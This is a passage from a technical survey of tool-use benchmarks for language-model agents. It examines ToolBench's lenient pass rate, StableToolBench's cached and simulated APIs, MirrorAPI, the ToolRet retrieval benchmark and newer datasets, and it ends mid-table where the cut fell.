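This explanation doesn't require the retriever to have found better substitutes, but it is also untested. If it is right, ToolLLaMA should do better with only the relevant APIs than with the full sample, which would be easy to test. The effect may be small, though, because ToolLLaMA's training examples came from ChatGPT working with the same kind of full sample, so the model had plenty of practice at ignoring unneeded APIs.

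### Passing without solving

The pass rate itself has a more serious problem. Du and colleagues point out that it counts unsolvable requests as successes:

pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

Whether a request is solvable depends on the tools provided. If a retriever returns only irrelevant APIs, the judge can label the request unsolvable, and the agent passes. To demonstrate this, Du and colleagues gave the agent randomly chosen APIs. With GPT-4 as the judge, the pass rate was 99.0%.

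In the identity S = c·a + (1 − c)·b, this makes b very high when retrieval fails completely, so a terrible retriever could score better than a perfect one. The effect is weaker for an ordinary mistake, such as finding only one of two necessary APIs, because the judge should still call the request solvable and the model can fail. The formula also simplifies the original rules, which fail a made-up answer to an unsolvable request. But the flaw is worst when comparing correct tools with retrieved ones, which is the comparison that matters here.

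Guo, Cheng and colleagues reran ChatGPT three times on the 200 requests of I1-Inst., both with a single chain of steps and with depth-first search. Their results show how many passes came from solved requests. Each cell gives the counts for the three runs.

| Method | Judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 23, 29, 40 | 19, 16, 20 | 66, 63, 75 |
| Depth-first search | 68, 59, 54 | 17, 20, 22 | 101, 93, 110 |

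With depth-first search, the judge marked about 20 answers as solved and about 100 passed, so roughly four in five passing answers had not been marked as solved. (These counts are slightly inconsistent with the published rules, perhaps because the judge labeled each attempt several times.) Many APIs had stopped working by February 2024, when these runs took place (see the next section), so the share of solved requests was probably higher in 2023.

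The search also hardly increased the number of solved requests. Its higher pass rate came mostly from the judge labeling about twice as many requests unsolvable, even though both methods had the same requests and tools. This may be because under the rules a model passes if it tries every API and finds nothing useful, and a longer search tries more APIs. With stricter scoring, Du and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the search, which raised GPT-3.5 from 28.3% to 33.5% and GPT-4 from 29.6% to 38.9%. The original paper reported gains of 25 points for ChatGPT and 14 for GPT-4.

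Many of the test requests also seem to have been impossible from the start. Du and colleagues reviewed all 1,100 by hand and kept 632. They removed requests with missing details, such as an unspecified phone number, and requests with fake values, such as nonexistent web addresses, which ChatGPT had been prompted to make up. They also removed requests that were too vague or that named a specific API, so not all of the 468 were strictly unsolvable. Still, a model that refused all 468 and solved only a quarter of the rest could have had a pass rate of about 57% under the original rules.

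### The same comparison with stricter scoring

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 632 remaining requests. They did not assess whether the requests were solvable and counted only those that GPT-4 judged solved. The table shows results for ToolLLaMA and GPT-4 as agents, both with depth-first search. "Retrieved" means tools from the retriever that Qin and colleagues trained.

| Group | Requests | ToolLLaMA, oracle | ToolLLaMA, retrieved | GPT-4, oracle | GPT-4, retrieved |
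|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | 115 | 29.4 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| I1-Tool | 132 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 49.2 | 46.2 |
| I1-Cat. | 142 | 37.1 | 38.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| I2-Inst. | 107 | 19.6 | 21.5 | 38.3 | 23.4 |
| I2-Cat. | 98 | 22.4 | 15.1 | 39.8 | 24.5 |
| I3-Inst. | 38 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 2.6 |
| Average | 632 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 38.9 | 31.8 |

ToolLLaMA's scores are far below the original 67%, but it still does nearly as well with the retriever as with the oracle. Its average loss of 2.7 points is within a margin of about 4.7. The lenient pass rate therefore explains why the original scores were so high, but it can't fully explain why the oracle and the retriever scored about the same.

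GPT-4, by contrast, scored 7.1 points lower with retrieved tools than with the oracle, more than the margin of about 5.1. The entire loss came from requests that need several tools. GPT-4 lost about 15 points on each of the three multi-tool groups, but on the three single-tool groups it did about as well with retrieved tools (46.7% on average) as with the oracle (45.7%).

Incomplete retrieval is the most likely reason. Five results are often enough to cover the APIs of one tool, but they can easily miss one of several tools, leaving out part of what the user asked for. ToolLLaMA solved few multi-tool requests even with the oracle, so its score had less room to fall. The original tie may reflect ToolLLaMA's limits as much as the retriever's quality. Consistent with this, *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) found that better retrieval raised the pass rate of Qwen3-30B, a newer open model, by 8% to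 9% on multi-tool requests from StableToolBench.

Du and colleagues also ran ToolLLaMA with OpenAI's embeddings in place of the trained retriever, which the original paper had not done. The score fell from 22.9% to 8.5%, so the choice of retriever mattered a great deal on this benchmark. This did not show in the original comparison because it compared the oracle only with a retriever trained on very similar requests. Shi and colleagues later tried other retrievers on ToolBench requests, and the section on ToolRet covers their results.

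### How far to trust the judge

Stricter rules help only if the judge applies them correctly, and later checks of ChatGPT were less favorable than the original 87.1%. Du and colleagues compared judges with people on answers from I1-Inst. and found 73.9% agreement for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and 96.5% for GPT-4. Guo, Cheng and colleagues had three people label samples of each kind of decision:

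| Decision | Cases | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request solvable? | 100 | 65% | 80% |
| Does the answer solve it? | 50 | 68% | 74% |
| Which of two answers is better? | 50 | 56% | 78% |

For GPT-3.5, the last figure is barely better than chance, which makes the original win rates difficult to interpret. The two checks also gave different figures for GPT-4, 96.5% and 74%. The second figure comes from only 50 cases, but its margin of error of about 12 points is too small to explain the gap. The checks used answers from different agents, and some answers may be easier to judge than others. Qin and colleagues noted that even human experts often disagreed about which of two solutions was better.

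Later papers have mostly moved away from the original pass rate. *EcoAct* (2024) adopts the stricter formula of Du and colleagues. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) adds a score based only on the request and the final answer, since users care less about how the model got there. Its judge, a small model trained for the task, matched human labels 88.3% of the time. *ToolOmni* (2026) counts only solvable requests and uses GPT-5 as the judge.

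Scoring is still unreliable in newer benchmarks. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 attempts from four current tool-use benchmarks, two of which use language models as judges. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases (18.5%). The benchmarks had failed some correct solutions and passed some incomplete ones.

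## StableToolBench: the same requests with fixed tool responses

The pass rates on Tsinghua ToolBench came from live web APIs in 2023, so anyone who runs the same model on the same requests later may get different tool responses. In early 2024, Guo, Cheng and colleagues tried to reproduce some of the original results and then built StableToolBench, a version of the benchmark that relies mainly on stored and simulated responses.

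### The failed replication

Guo and colleagues kept the original settings and ran ChatGPT and ToolLLaMA on the I1-Instruction group. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Model and method | Reported | Reproduced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single chain | 41.5 | 35.2 | −6.3 |
| ChatGPT, depth-first search | 54.5 | 53.2 | −1.3 |
| ToolLLaMA, single chain | 25.0 | 15.0 | −10.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, depth-first search | 57.0 | 34.0 | −23.0 |

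(The paper prints the first change as −32.5%, which fits a reproduced score of 28.0, so one of its two figures is wrong.)

With 200 requests, the margin of error for these differences is 8 to 10 points, and only ToolLLaMA's losses exceed it. Broken APIs can't fully explain those losses, because both models had the same tools and ChatGPT lost little with depth-first search.

To find out how many still worked, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 write a test call for each of the 16,464 APIs. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded, 6.4% failed for lack of authorization, and 49.2% failed because the API was unavailable. Of the 8,095 unavailable APIs, 4,247 failed because of errors in how ToolBench processed the documentation, and StableToolBench corrects these errors. The remaining failures, including the authorization failures, affected about 30% of the collection, and some may have come from badly written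 test calls.

When Guo and colleagues simulated broken tools by making a random share of the working ones return a message with no useful information, the models' scores on I1-Instruction fell considerably. *CodeTool* (2025), a later study by another group, also describes the original test set as hard to reproduce because many tools are inaccessible, and uses StableToolBench instead.

The inconsistent judge added more variation. It could also answer "unsure", and the scoring program then often decided between pass and fail at random.

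### Stored responses, simulated responses and a new score

StableToolBench places a virtual server between the agent and the web. When the agent calls an API, the server first looks for a stored response to a call with exactly the same arguments. If there is none, it calls the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response based on the API's documentation and up to five stored calls. The server saves each new response, so the next identical call gets the same result.

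By February 2024, the cache held 164,980 responses. When Guo and colleagues reran four methods whose earlier calls were in the cache, it covered about 97% of the new calls. Coverage was lower for newer models, at 76% to 91%. An earlier version of the cache with 92% of the entries had covered only about 35% of calls for all of these methods. High coverage therefore seems to require recent runs by the same or similar agents, and a new agent that calls tools with different arguments will depend more on the simulator.

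The second change was to fix in advance which requests count as solvable. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 each assessed all 1,100 requests. StableToolBench kept the 765 that "more than two" models considered solvable, which literally means all three. Du and colleagues had kept 632, so StableToolBench contains at least 133 requests that they rejected. The relative difference is largest for I3, where StableToolBench has 61 requests and Du and colleagues had 38. Gemini Pro's judgments of solvability matched human labels 82% of the time, and Claude 2's matched 71% of the time.

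The main score is the solvable pass rate, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

solvable pass rate = (solved + 0.5 · unsure) / all solvable requests

An agent can no longer pass just because the judge considers its tools useless. The solvable win rate compares pairs of answers much as the original win rate did, but uses GPT-4 as the judge.

### How stable the scores became

Guo and colleagues repeated the test with disabled tools, this time using the virtual server. GPT-3.5 with depth-first search scored 68.1 with all tools working and 67.3 with half of them disabled, while GPT-4 scored 69.7 and 69.9, respectively. Across eight combinations of model and method, no score changed by more than 3.5 points, and the largest changes were increases.

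The server sent calls to disabled tools straight to the simulator, so the agent still received a useful response. The test therefore shows that replacing real responses with simulated ones hardly changed the average score. Scores changed by up to about 4 points when the simulator used another version of GPT-4 Turbo or a different randomness setting.

The scores were less stable when the judge changed. The paper reports two sets of solvable pass rates for the same agents on the same 765 requests, one from February 2024, when the judge was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, and one from May, when it was the April release.

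| Agent, with depth-first search | February 2024 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 68.1 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | 69.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4 | 69.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2 | 60.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score in February, but both versions of GPT-3.5 were ahead of it in May. The agents' answers may also have differed between the two dates, so the judge may not account for the whole change. The paper's error margins, mostly around 1 point, come from judging one set of answers three times, so they don't include the variation from using a new version of the judge or running the agent again.

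### How realistic the simulated responses were

Guo and colleagues showed three people pairs of real and simulated responses for 70 APIs and asked which looked more like a real one. They most often called it a tie, and when they did choose, they picked the simulated response more often than the real one. A reviewer separately checked 50 simulated responses and found that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

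These tests measure whether a response is plausible, so an invented temperature for Houston could pass. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, by some of the same researchers, instead compares simulated responses with the real API's responses. It also introduces MirrorAPI, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate APIs. The model was trained on 95,272 calls and responses from 7,437 APIs, most of them apparently real and some written by GPT-4o.

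The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Test calls | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIs in MirrorAPI's training data | 10–15 | 12–16 | 74–86 |
| New APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 |

The responses that GPT-4o and o1-preview wrote from documentation shared little wording with the real ones. MirrorAPI did far better on familiar APIs, but its advantage was much smaller on successful calls to new APIs. On those calls, GPT-4o as a judge rated o1-preview higher than MirrorAPI for following the documentation and the request (7.67 against 6.86 out of 10).

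The researchers also wrote 158 new requests for APIs that still worked, and ran three agents on them with real tools, with GPT-4o simulating the tools, and with MirrorAPI. The agents' scores with MirrorAPI were close to their scores with real tools, but their scores with GPT-4o were clearly lower. This casts some doubt on the original StableToolBench, whose simulator also worked from documentation and a few examples. The earlier test with disabled tools had found no such drop in scores, but it used a different simulator and different requests.

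For the benchmark, the researchers trained MirrorAPI further on about 110,000 cached calls, which raised its BLEU score on other cached calls from 27.1 to 84.9. In this environment, with GPT-4o as the judge, ToolLLaMA with depth-first search had an average solvable pass rate of 22.9. Its 2024 score was 46.6, but the two scores are not comparable because both the tools and the judge had changed.

GPT-4o also judged the ToolLLaMA answers that Qin and colleagues released with the original benchmark. It gave them 7.4% on I1-Instruction, compared with the 57.0% reported in the original paper. The MirrorAPI paper attributes the low scores to a stricter judge and the many failed tools in the released runs.

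### The cost of tools that rarely fail

StableToolBench instructs its GPT-4 simulator to leave the error field empty and to invent useful content if the stored examples are mostly error messages. An agent may therefore never need to handle a timeout or an expired password, and it may get a helpful answer to a faulty call. In the MirrorAPI tests, GPT-4o's responses to calls that had failed in reality scored 2.06 out of 10 for consistency with the documentation and the request, while MirrorAPI's scored 8.28.

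Simulated responses could also hide retrieval errors. A real API for hotel prices may have no data for the user's town, but a simulator can make up a price. If the retriever supplied that API instead of the right one, the agent could still appear to succeed. This would raise b, the success rate without the correct tools, in the identity S = c·a + (1 − c)·b.

MirrorAPI solves only part of the problem. Its developers kept about 10,000 failed calls in the training data, all with missing or incorrect parameters, and they say it does not simulate connection failures. *ToolOmni*, which uses MirrorAPI when there is no stored response, nevertheless describes MirrorAPI as simulating authentication errors and service timeouts.

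In StableToolBench, language models can supply the tool's response, decide whether a request is solvable, and judge the final answer. The judge can check whether the answer agrees with the tool's response, but often nobody knows whether that response is true.

### Given and retrieved tools, 2025 and 2026

ToolOmni is a 4-billion-parameter agent that can search for tools several times before it calls them. It was tested on StableToolBench both with the correct tools supplied and with tools it had found itself, and GPT-5 was the judge. The paper's win rates are exact fractions with denominators of 163, 106 and 61, so the scores evidently cover only the three Instruction groups. The margins in the table use the same formula as those for ToolLLaMA in the previous section.

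| Group | Requests | Given | Retrieved | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 163 | 60.7 | 59.2 | −1.5 | ±10.6 |
| I2 | 106 | 50.9 | 58.1 | +7.2 | ±13.4 |
| I3 | 61 | 52.5 | 45.1 | −7.4 | ±17.7 |
| Average of groups | 330 | 54.7 | 54.1 | −0.6 | ±8.2 |

Retrieved tools did about as well as the correct ones, as with ToolLLaMA in 2023, but this time unsolvable requests did not pass automatically. The margins of error are wide, though, and ToolOmni was trained on ToolBench requests using the retriever built for ToolBench. Replacing the correct tools with retrieved ones might lower its score much more on an unfamiliar collection.

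In the same paper, ToolLLaMA scores 42.9 with the correct tools and 43.3 with retrieved ones, while GPT-3.5 falls from 53.0 to 42.4. The drop for GPT-3.5 is larger than its margin of about 8 points, but the comparison may not be fair. The 42.4 is based on three scores that are identical to figures *ToolWeaver* (2026) attributes to an earlier paper, so a different judge may have produced them.

Irrelevant tools can also change scores. When the ToolOmni researchers added 15 plausible but unneeded tools to I3 requests, ToolLLaMA's score fell from 39.3 to 20.5. ToolOmni's score fell at first as they added tools, then rose to 58.2 with all 15. The researchers suggest that ToolOmni found substitutes among the extra tools, but with 61 requests the rise could be due to chance.

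*Beyond Single-Shot* compares six search methods using the same agent, Qwen3-30B, but has no run in which the agent is given the correct tools. The solvable pass rate ranged from 48.3 to 60.2 on the 124 requests of I2-Category and from 28.6 to 48.3 on the 61 requests of I3. Re-Invoke, which uses a language model to identify the user's intentions before searching, scored 6.0 points higher than a plain search on I2-Category but 11.7 points lower on I3. The gap of nearly 20 points between the best and worst methods on I3 exceeds the margin of error of about 17 points, but comparing the highest and lowest of six scores makes a large gap more likely to occur by chance.

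*DeepAgent* (2025) makes a wider comparison, testing agents on five benchmarks with given tools and with retrieved ones. Its ToolBench scores are all whole percentages, which is consistent with the 100 original I3 requests but not with StableToolBench's 61. The table shows average success rates across the nine baselines, each of which pairs a language model with a standard agent method.

| Benchmark | Tools | Given | Retrieved | Difference |
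|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, I3 | over 16,000 | 52.4 | 48.6 | −3.9 |
| ToolHop | 3,912 | 42.5 | 22.3 | −20.2 |
| API-Bank | 73 | 69.2 | 17.1 | −52.1 |
| TMDB (film database) | 54 | 54.6 | 23.9 | −30.7 |
| Spotify | 40 | 45.6 | 17.9 | −27.7 |

ToolBench has by far the largest collection but by far the smallest loss, even though the retriever found the right tools no more reliably there than elsewhere. A second score, which measures how closely the agent's calls matched the reference solution, fell from 64.4 to 21.5 on ToolBench. The agents mostly used other tools and succeeded almost as often. Some of these tools were probably good substitutes, but a lenient judge would also make the loss look small. In either case, a small loss on ToolBench is poor evidence that an agent can cope with bad retrieval elsewhere.

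### Retriever effects and judge effects

Changing the judge can affect the score much more than changing the retriever does in most of these experiments. ToolOmni's average with retrieved tools was 54.1 with GPT-5 as the judge, 32.0 with Gemini 3 and 79.2 with Qwen2.5-32B. The last figure may be inflated, because Qwen2.5-32B had checked the examples used to train ToolOmni. In the paper's table, ChatGPT scored slightly higher than ToolOmni when Gemini 3 was the judge, at 32.2, although the paper states that ToolOmni came first with every judge.

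Scores for the same agent also differ widely between papers. For ToolLLaMA with retrieved tools on I1-Instruction, the ToolOmni paper reports 43.1. ToolWeaver cites an earlier score of 56.1 but gets 28.9 in its own run, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and nearly 47,000 APIs to search. This 27-point range is larger than the gap between the best and worst search methods in *Beyond Single-Shot*.

Comparisons within one paper avoid most of this variation if the same judge scores both conditions. Their main weakness is the small number of requests. If about half the requests succeed, the margin of error for a difference between two runs is about 5 points with all 765 requests and about 18 with only the 61 from I3. Retrieval should matter most in I3, where the retriever has to find tools from several services, but I3 also gives the least precise measurement.

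## ToolRet: retrieval scored on its own, then connected to an agent

A benchmark that scores only retrieval doesn't need a judge, because a program can compare the retrieved tools with a fixed list of correct ones. Shi and colleagues built such a benchmark, ToolRet, in 2025. They then gave the retrieved tools to an agent to see how much its results improved with better retrieval.

### One collection from 34 datasets

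Shi and colleagues built ToolRet by merging 34 datasets released between August 2023 and December 2024, including Tsinghua ToolBench, SambaNova ToolBench and APIBench. Most of the 34 datasets test how well language models call tools. Each ToolRet test case pairs a request with the tools labeled correct in its original dataset, and the retriever has to find those tools among the tools from all the datasets.

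Some datasets had many similar requests, so the researchers grouped each dataset's requests by similarity and kept one random request from each group. The number of groups equaled the number of tools in the dataset. If a dataset had more tools than requests, they kept every request. The resulting benchmark has 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools, divided into three categories by documentation format.

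| Category | Documentation | Requests | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web APIs | structured description of a web service | 4,916 | 36,978 |
| Code functions | source code | 950 | 3,794 |
| Customized apps | plain-language description | 1,749 | 2,443 |

The average score is the mean of the three category scores, so code functions make up a third of it even though they account for only an eighth of the requests.

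### How general retrievers scored

The table gives average NDCG@10 in three conditions. In the first, the retriever received only the request. In the second, it also received an instruction the researchers had added to each request. In the third, it received only the request and searched only the tools from that request's original dataset.

| Retriever | Request only | With instruction | Original dataset's tools only |
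|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.3 | 36.5 | 50.1 |
| ColBERT | 19.5 | 23.8 | 48.1 |
| COLT | 19.3 | 26.8 | not reported |
| bge-large | 23.0 | 38.5 | 53.3 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 29.0 | 46.0 | 56.6 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 33.8 | 42.7 | 59.7 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | 35.5 | 47.5 | 62.1 |

ColBERT is a dense retriever that compares texts word by word instead of using one vector for each text. COLT is a dense retriever trained specifically to find tools. The next three are general-purpose embedding models. The last is a re-ranker, which reorders the results of another retriever, here NV-Embed-v1.

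Given only the request, the best re-ranker raised the score of NV-Embed-v1's list by just 1.7 points from 33.8, while MonoT5 lowered it to 28.9 and GPT-3.5 lowered it to about 30. BM25's first ten results included all the correct tools for only 22% of requests, and the best re-ranker's did for only 34%.

Shi and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that requests share few words with the correct tools' documents. They measured this overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It was 0.06 on ToolRet, compared with 0.27 on MTEB (a standard set of retrieval tests) and 0.34 on MS MARCO (a collection of web-search questions and passages).

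The other suggested cause is the shift from ordinary search to tool search. Retrievers such as ColBERT learned from MS MARCO to match a question with a passage that answers it, but a tool's document only describes something that could produce the answer. Retrievers that did better on MTEB also tended to do better on ToolRet (correlation 0.79), but their scores on ToolRet were lower.

Low word overlap can't explain the whole pattern. It should hurt BM25 the most, yet BM25 beat ColBERT and several other dense retrievers. The shift from ordinary search to tool retrieval fits this result better. COLT's score of 19.3 suggests that training on tools doesn't necessarily help if the training data differs too much from the test data.

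The size and mixture of the collection probably matter at least as much as the choice of retriever. When BM25 searched only the tools from each query's original dataset, its score rose by 28 points, more than the difference between any two retrievers in the table. Part of this gain is trivial, because one of the datasets has 11 weather tools and any list of ten includes nearly all of them. But the smaller collections also leave out tools from other datasets that could do the same job and that ToolRet would count as wrong.

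### Instructions written from the answer

Adding an instruction raised every retriever's average in the table. Shi and colleagues included instructions because an agent may pass its retriever more context than the user's original words. For a request to transcribe an audio file, for example, the instruction is to find tools that process audio and produce an accurate transcript.

The problem with ToolRet's instructions is that GPT-4o wrote them using the documentation of the correct tools as well as the request. Its prompt asked for about 20 words "incorporating the functional characteristics of the tools". Five people then reviewed the instructions and, among other checks, revised any that didn't describe the features of all the correct tools.

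An agent searching for a tool has no such information, because it doesn't yet know which tool is correct. One request in ToolRet asks for a two-sample t-test, which compares the averages of two groups. According to its description, the correct tool returns the t-statistic and the p-value. The instruction includes both terms, although the user didn't mention them.

BM25's results suggest that such hints account for much of the gain. BM25 can only match the words of an instruction, not follow it, yet it gained 14.1 points, compared with 8.9 for NV-Embed-v1, which was trained to follow instructions. On code functions, BM25's score nearly doubled, from 21.2 to 41.9.

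An agent could also have produced some of the added words itself by sensibly rewording the request. To measure the benefit of such rewording, GPT-4o would have to write the instructions without seeing the tools. Until someone runs this test, the scores without instructions are the safer guide to real use.

Comparisons between papers also need care. For example, BM25's published recall@10 of 24.6 for web APIs was measured without instructions, and it rises to 34.2 when they are included.

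### Correct tools without a label

Merging the datasets can also leave the labels incomplete. A request from one dataset may be served equally well by a tool from another, but ToolRet counts only tools from the request's original dataset as correct, so a retriever that finds the other tool gets no credit.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge this objection but defend their approach. They argue that people usually choose the most suitable of several similar tools, and they treat the originally labeled tool as the most suitable. They also point out that similar tools differ in their details. For a user who wants news articles in Chinese, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without it, and a good retriever should tell them apart.

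The original labels are a weak guide to the best tool in the merged collection, though the point about details is fair. Whoever labeled a request worked with one dataset's tools and couldn't compare them with everything ToolRet added later. Some labels look doubtful even without that comparison. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants a grocery store near 123 Main Street with a good selection of limes. Of the three tools labeled correct, one searches for a grocery, one returns a random pastry recipe, and one lists food items.

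Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, measured how much the missing labels matter. They used Tool-DE, a version of ToolRet with expanded tool documentation and 7,360 requests, and looked for substitutes in three stages:

1. A language model split each request into steps, one for each labeled tool.
2. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, proposed 20 tools for each step, and another language model decided which of them could replace the labeled tool.
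3. A third language model checked whether the tools would work in combination. An identifier from one company's service, for example, is usually useless in another's.

The researchers found substitutes for 67.9% of the steps. For a request to list historical events on a certain date, five tools could provide the list, but only one had a label. On average, a request had 5.3 valid combinations of tools, including the original.

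Zhu and colleagues then scored each retriever against whichever valid combination best matched its results. This raised average NDCG@10 by 4.6 to 8.5 points across eight general retrievers. So the objection is correct, but missing labels explain only a modest part of the low scores.

The new labels had a larger effect on the apparent benefit of training. Tool-Embed-4B, a version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B trained to find tools, scored 7.2 points higher than the original model under the old labels but only 3.8 points higher under the new ones. For a pair of smaller models, the advantage fell from 6.4 to 4.5 points. The researchers conclude that 30% to 47% of the reported gain came from learning which tools were labeled rather than from getting better at finding useful tools.

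This estimate may be too high, because Qwen3-Embedding-4B also proposed the substitutes. A tool it failed to find couldn't become a valid answer, which may have favored this model and its relatives. The three Qwen3 models in the test did gain the most from the new labels, at 7.5 to 8.5 points, while the other five gained 4.6 to 6.3. A fairer test would pool candidates from several unrelated retrievers.

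The language models also judged the substitutes from their documentation, without running them. Some evidence suggests that many would work. When Zhu and colleagues gave an agent substitute combinations on 568 ToolBench tasks, it passed more often than with the oracle tools in all six groups, by 3.5 to 6.5 points. These differences are too small to show that the substitutes were better, but the agent would probably have done worse if most of them were useless.

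### What better retrieval did for an agent

To test how retrieval affects task success, Shi and colleagues replaced the oracle tools on Tsinghua ToolBench with tools retrieved from ToolRet's full collection. GPT-3.5 passed 50.6% of single-tool requests with tools retrieved by bge-large, compared with 62.0% with the oracle tools. If they used all 600 single-tool requests in ToolRet, the margin of error for this 11.4-point loss is about 5.6 points.

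This seems to conflict with the original ToolBench result, in which retrieved tools scored as well as the oracle. But the retriever in that experiment had been trained on ToolBench requests, while bge-large was a general-purpose model.

The researchers then trained bge-large and three other retrievers on 205,826 examples. Each example paired a request and an instruction with the correct tools and with ten wrong ones. Let s(t) be the similarity between a tool t and the combined request and instruction. The training, a form of contrastive learning, minimizes this loss:

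loss = −(1/|T|) · Σ log[ eˢ⁽ᵗ⁾ / (eˢ⁽ᵗ⁾ + Σ eˢ⁽ⁿ⁾) ]

The outer sum covers the correct tools t in the set T, and the inner sum covers the wrong tools n. For the wrong tools, the researchers chose highly ranked tools without a label. Some of these were probably valid substitutes, in which case training taught the retriever to reject them. This would help explain why part of the training gain disappeared in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

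With the trained version of bge-large, GPT-3.5 passed 59.5% of single-tool requests, recovering 8.9 of the 11.4 points. The next table gives the averages for all four retrievers before and after training. G1 contains single-tool requests, and G2 and G3 contain multi-tool requests.

| Group | Retriever's NDCG@10 | GPT-3.5 pass rate | GPT-3.5, oracle | ToolLLaMA pass rate | ToolLLaMA, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
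| G1 | 38.7 → 68.6 | 49.6 → 57.5 | 62.0 | 42.3 → 47.3 | 53.6 |
| G2 | 10.1 → 17.3 | 52.7 → 60.2 | 57.2 | 44.8 → 48.8 | 50.8 |
| G3 | 35.9 → 64.4 | 56.1 → 60.1 | 67.4 | 38.9 → 43.5 | 49.1 |

Training the retrievers helped both agents in every group, by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. (The 10% to 20% improvement the paper claims is relative.) But the training data included the training sets of ToolBench and two other datasets in ToolRet, so the retrievers had already seen many requests written like the test requests. *Beyond Single-Shot* therefore treats test requests from these three datasets as familiar and only those from the rest of ToolRet as new.

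The retrieval scores also suggest that much of the benefit was specific to ToolBench. Training raised bge-large's NDCG@10 by 36.8 points on G1 but by only 9.9 points on ToolRet as a whole. The experiment therefore shows what a company might gain by training a retriever on requests that closely resemble its users' requests, but it is much weaker evidence of how a trained retriever would do with unfamiliar tools and requests.

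The strangest result is on G2, where the trained retrievers' NDCG@10 was only 17.3, yet GPT-3.5 passed more requests with their tools than with the oracle. In the identity S = c·a + (1 − c)·b, this means that b, the success rate without the complete set of labeled tools, must have been high. Good substitute tools or a lenient judge could explain this, as in the earlier ToolBench experiments, but the labels could also be wrong. The retriever that Qin and colleagues trained had an NDCG@5 of 77.9 on the same type of request, although it searched a smaller collection.

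NDCG was also a poor guide to which retriever would suit the agent best. Before training, e5-large had the highest NDCG on G1 (44.9), but GPT-3.5 passed 47.5% of requests with it, fewer than with any of the others. ToolLLaMA passed 47.8% with bge-base and 37.6% with bge-large, although their NDCG scores differed by less than 3 points.

### HumanMCP: requests from five kinds of user

ToolRet's requests come from existing datasets, and language models wrote many of them. Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026), in *HumanMCP*, argue that such requests are too uniform and make retrieval look more reliable than it is. In February 2026, they published requests for about 2,800 tools on 308 MCP servers, written in the style of five kinds of user:

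- novices who describe a problem in simple terms
- users who know what they want to achieve but not how
- users who know what type of tool they need
- technical users who describe the exact function without naming the tool
- experts who name the tool

GPT-4o-mini wrote the requests from the tools' descriptions. GPT-4o then checked whether each request fit the tool, suited the type of user, and sounded natural. It sent failed requests back for up to two more attempts.

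In the retrieval test, each retriever selected ten of 2,000 tools, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then chose one. In a comparison run, Gemini received all 2,000 tools. The scores are percentages.

| Tools in Gemini's prompt | Correct tool present | Gemini chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, top 10 | 61.1 | 59 |
| TF-IDF, top 10 | 75.2 | 68 |
| MiniLM, top 10 | 87.6 | 76 |
| All 2,000 | 100 | 65 |

Replacing BM25 with MiniLM, a small dense retriever, raised final accuracy by 17 points. Gemini did better with MiniLM's ten tools than with the full list, but worse with BM25's ten, so retrieval helped only when the retriever was good enough.

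Gemini can't choose a tool that isn't in its prompt, so b is zero in this test and the final accuracy is c·a. When the right tool was present, Gemini chose it 97% of the time with BM25 but only 87% of the time with MiniLM. The requests for which BM25 finds the right tool may be easier. The other nine tools MiniLM retrieved may also have been closer in meaning to the right one, and so harder to rule out. Whatever the reason, final accuracy gained less than the 26 points that retrieval did.

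The ranking of retrievers is very different from ToolRet's, where MiniLM scored 16.3 and BM25 22.3 without instructions. The requests here are more natural, but the tools, the collection's size and the labels also differ, so the reversal can't be attributed to the requests alone. Separate results for the five kinds of user would show the effect of wording more directly, but Laddha and colleagues don't report them. An expert's request that names the tool should be much easier than a novice's description of a problem.

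Despite the benchmark's name, a language model wrote all of the requests. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the requests contain fewer typing errors, sentence fragments and unusual phrases than real ones.

### ToolSense: shorter requests for ToolBench's tools

In *ToolSense*, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) compare two styles of request for the same catalog of about 47,000 ToolBench APIs. They describe ToolBench's standard requests as verbose and fully specified, with a story around the task and many details that repeat the API's documentation. They argue that real users are more likely to type something like "Create a branded short link for our product page".

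A language model wrote 500 short requests of this kind. About a third had one correct tool, another third had two or three, and the rest had four or more. For each request, the model saw one API and its closest neighbors in the catalog, and could label any of them as correct. This leaves fewer substitutes unlabeled. In SAP's *Project ToolSense*, the public release of the code and data, the requests are in a business style, such as "Show me all open purchase orders".

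The study mainly examines an unusual type of retriever based on a method called ToolGen. A language model learns a separate token for each tool and produces that token in response to a suitable request, instead of searching documents. Hathidara and colleagues trained such a model from Gemma3-4B, first on tool descriptions and then on ToolBench requests. They then repeated the second stage with short requests instead. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one correct tool was in the top 50.

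| Retriever | ToolBench single-tool requests | Short requests |
|---|---|---|
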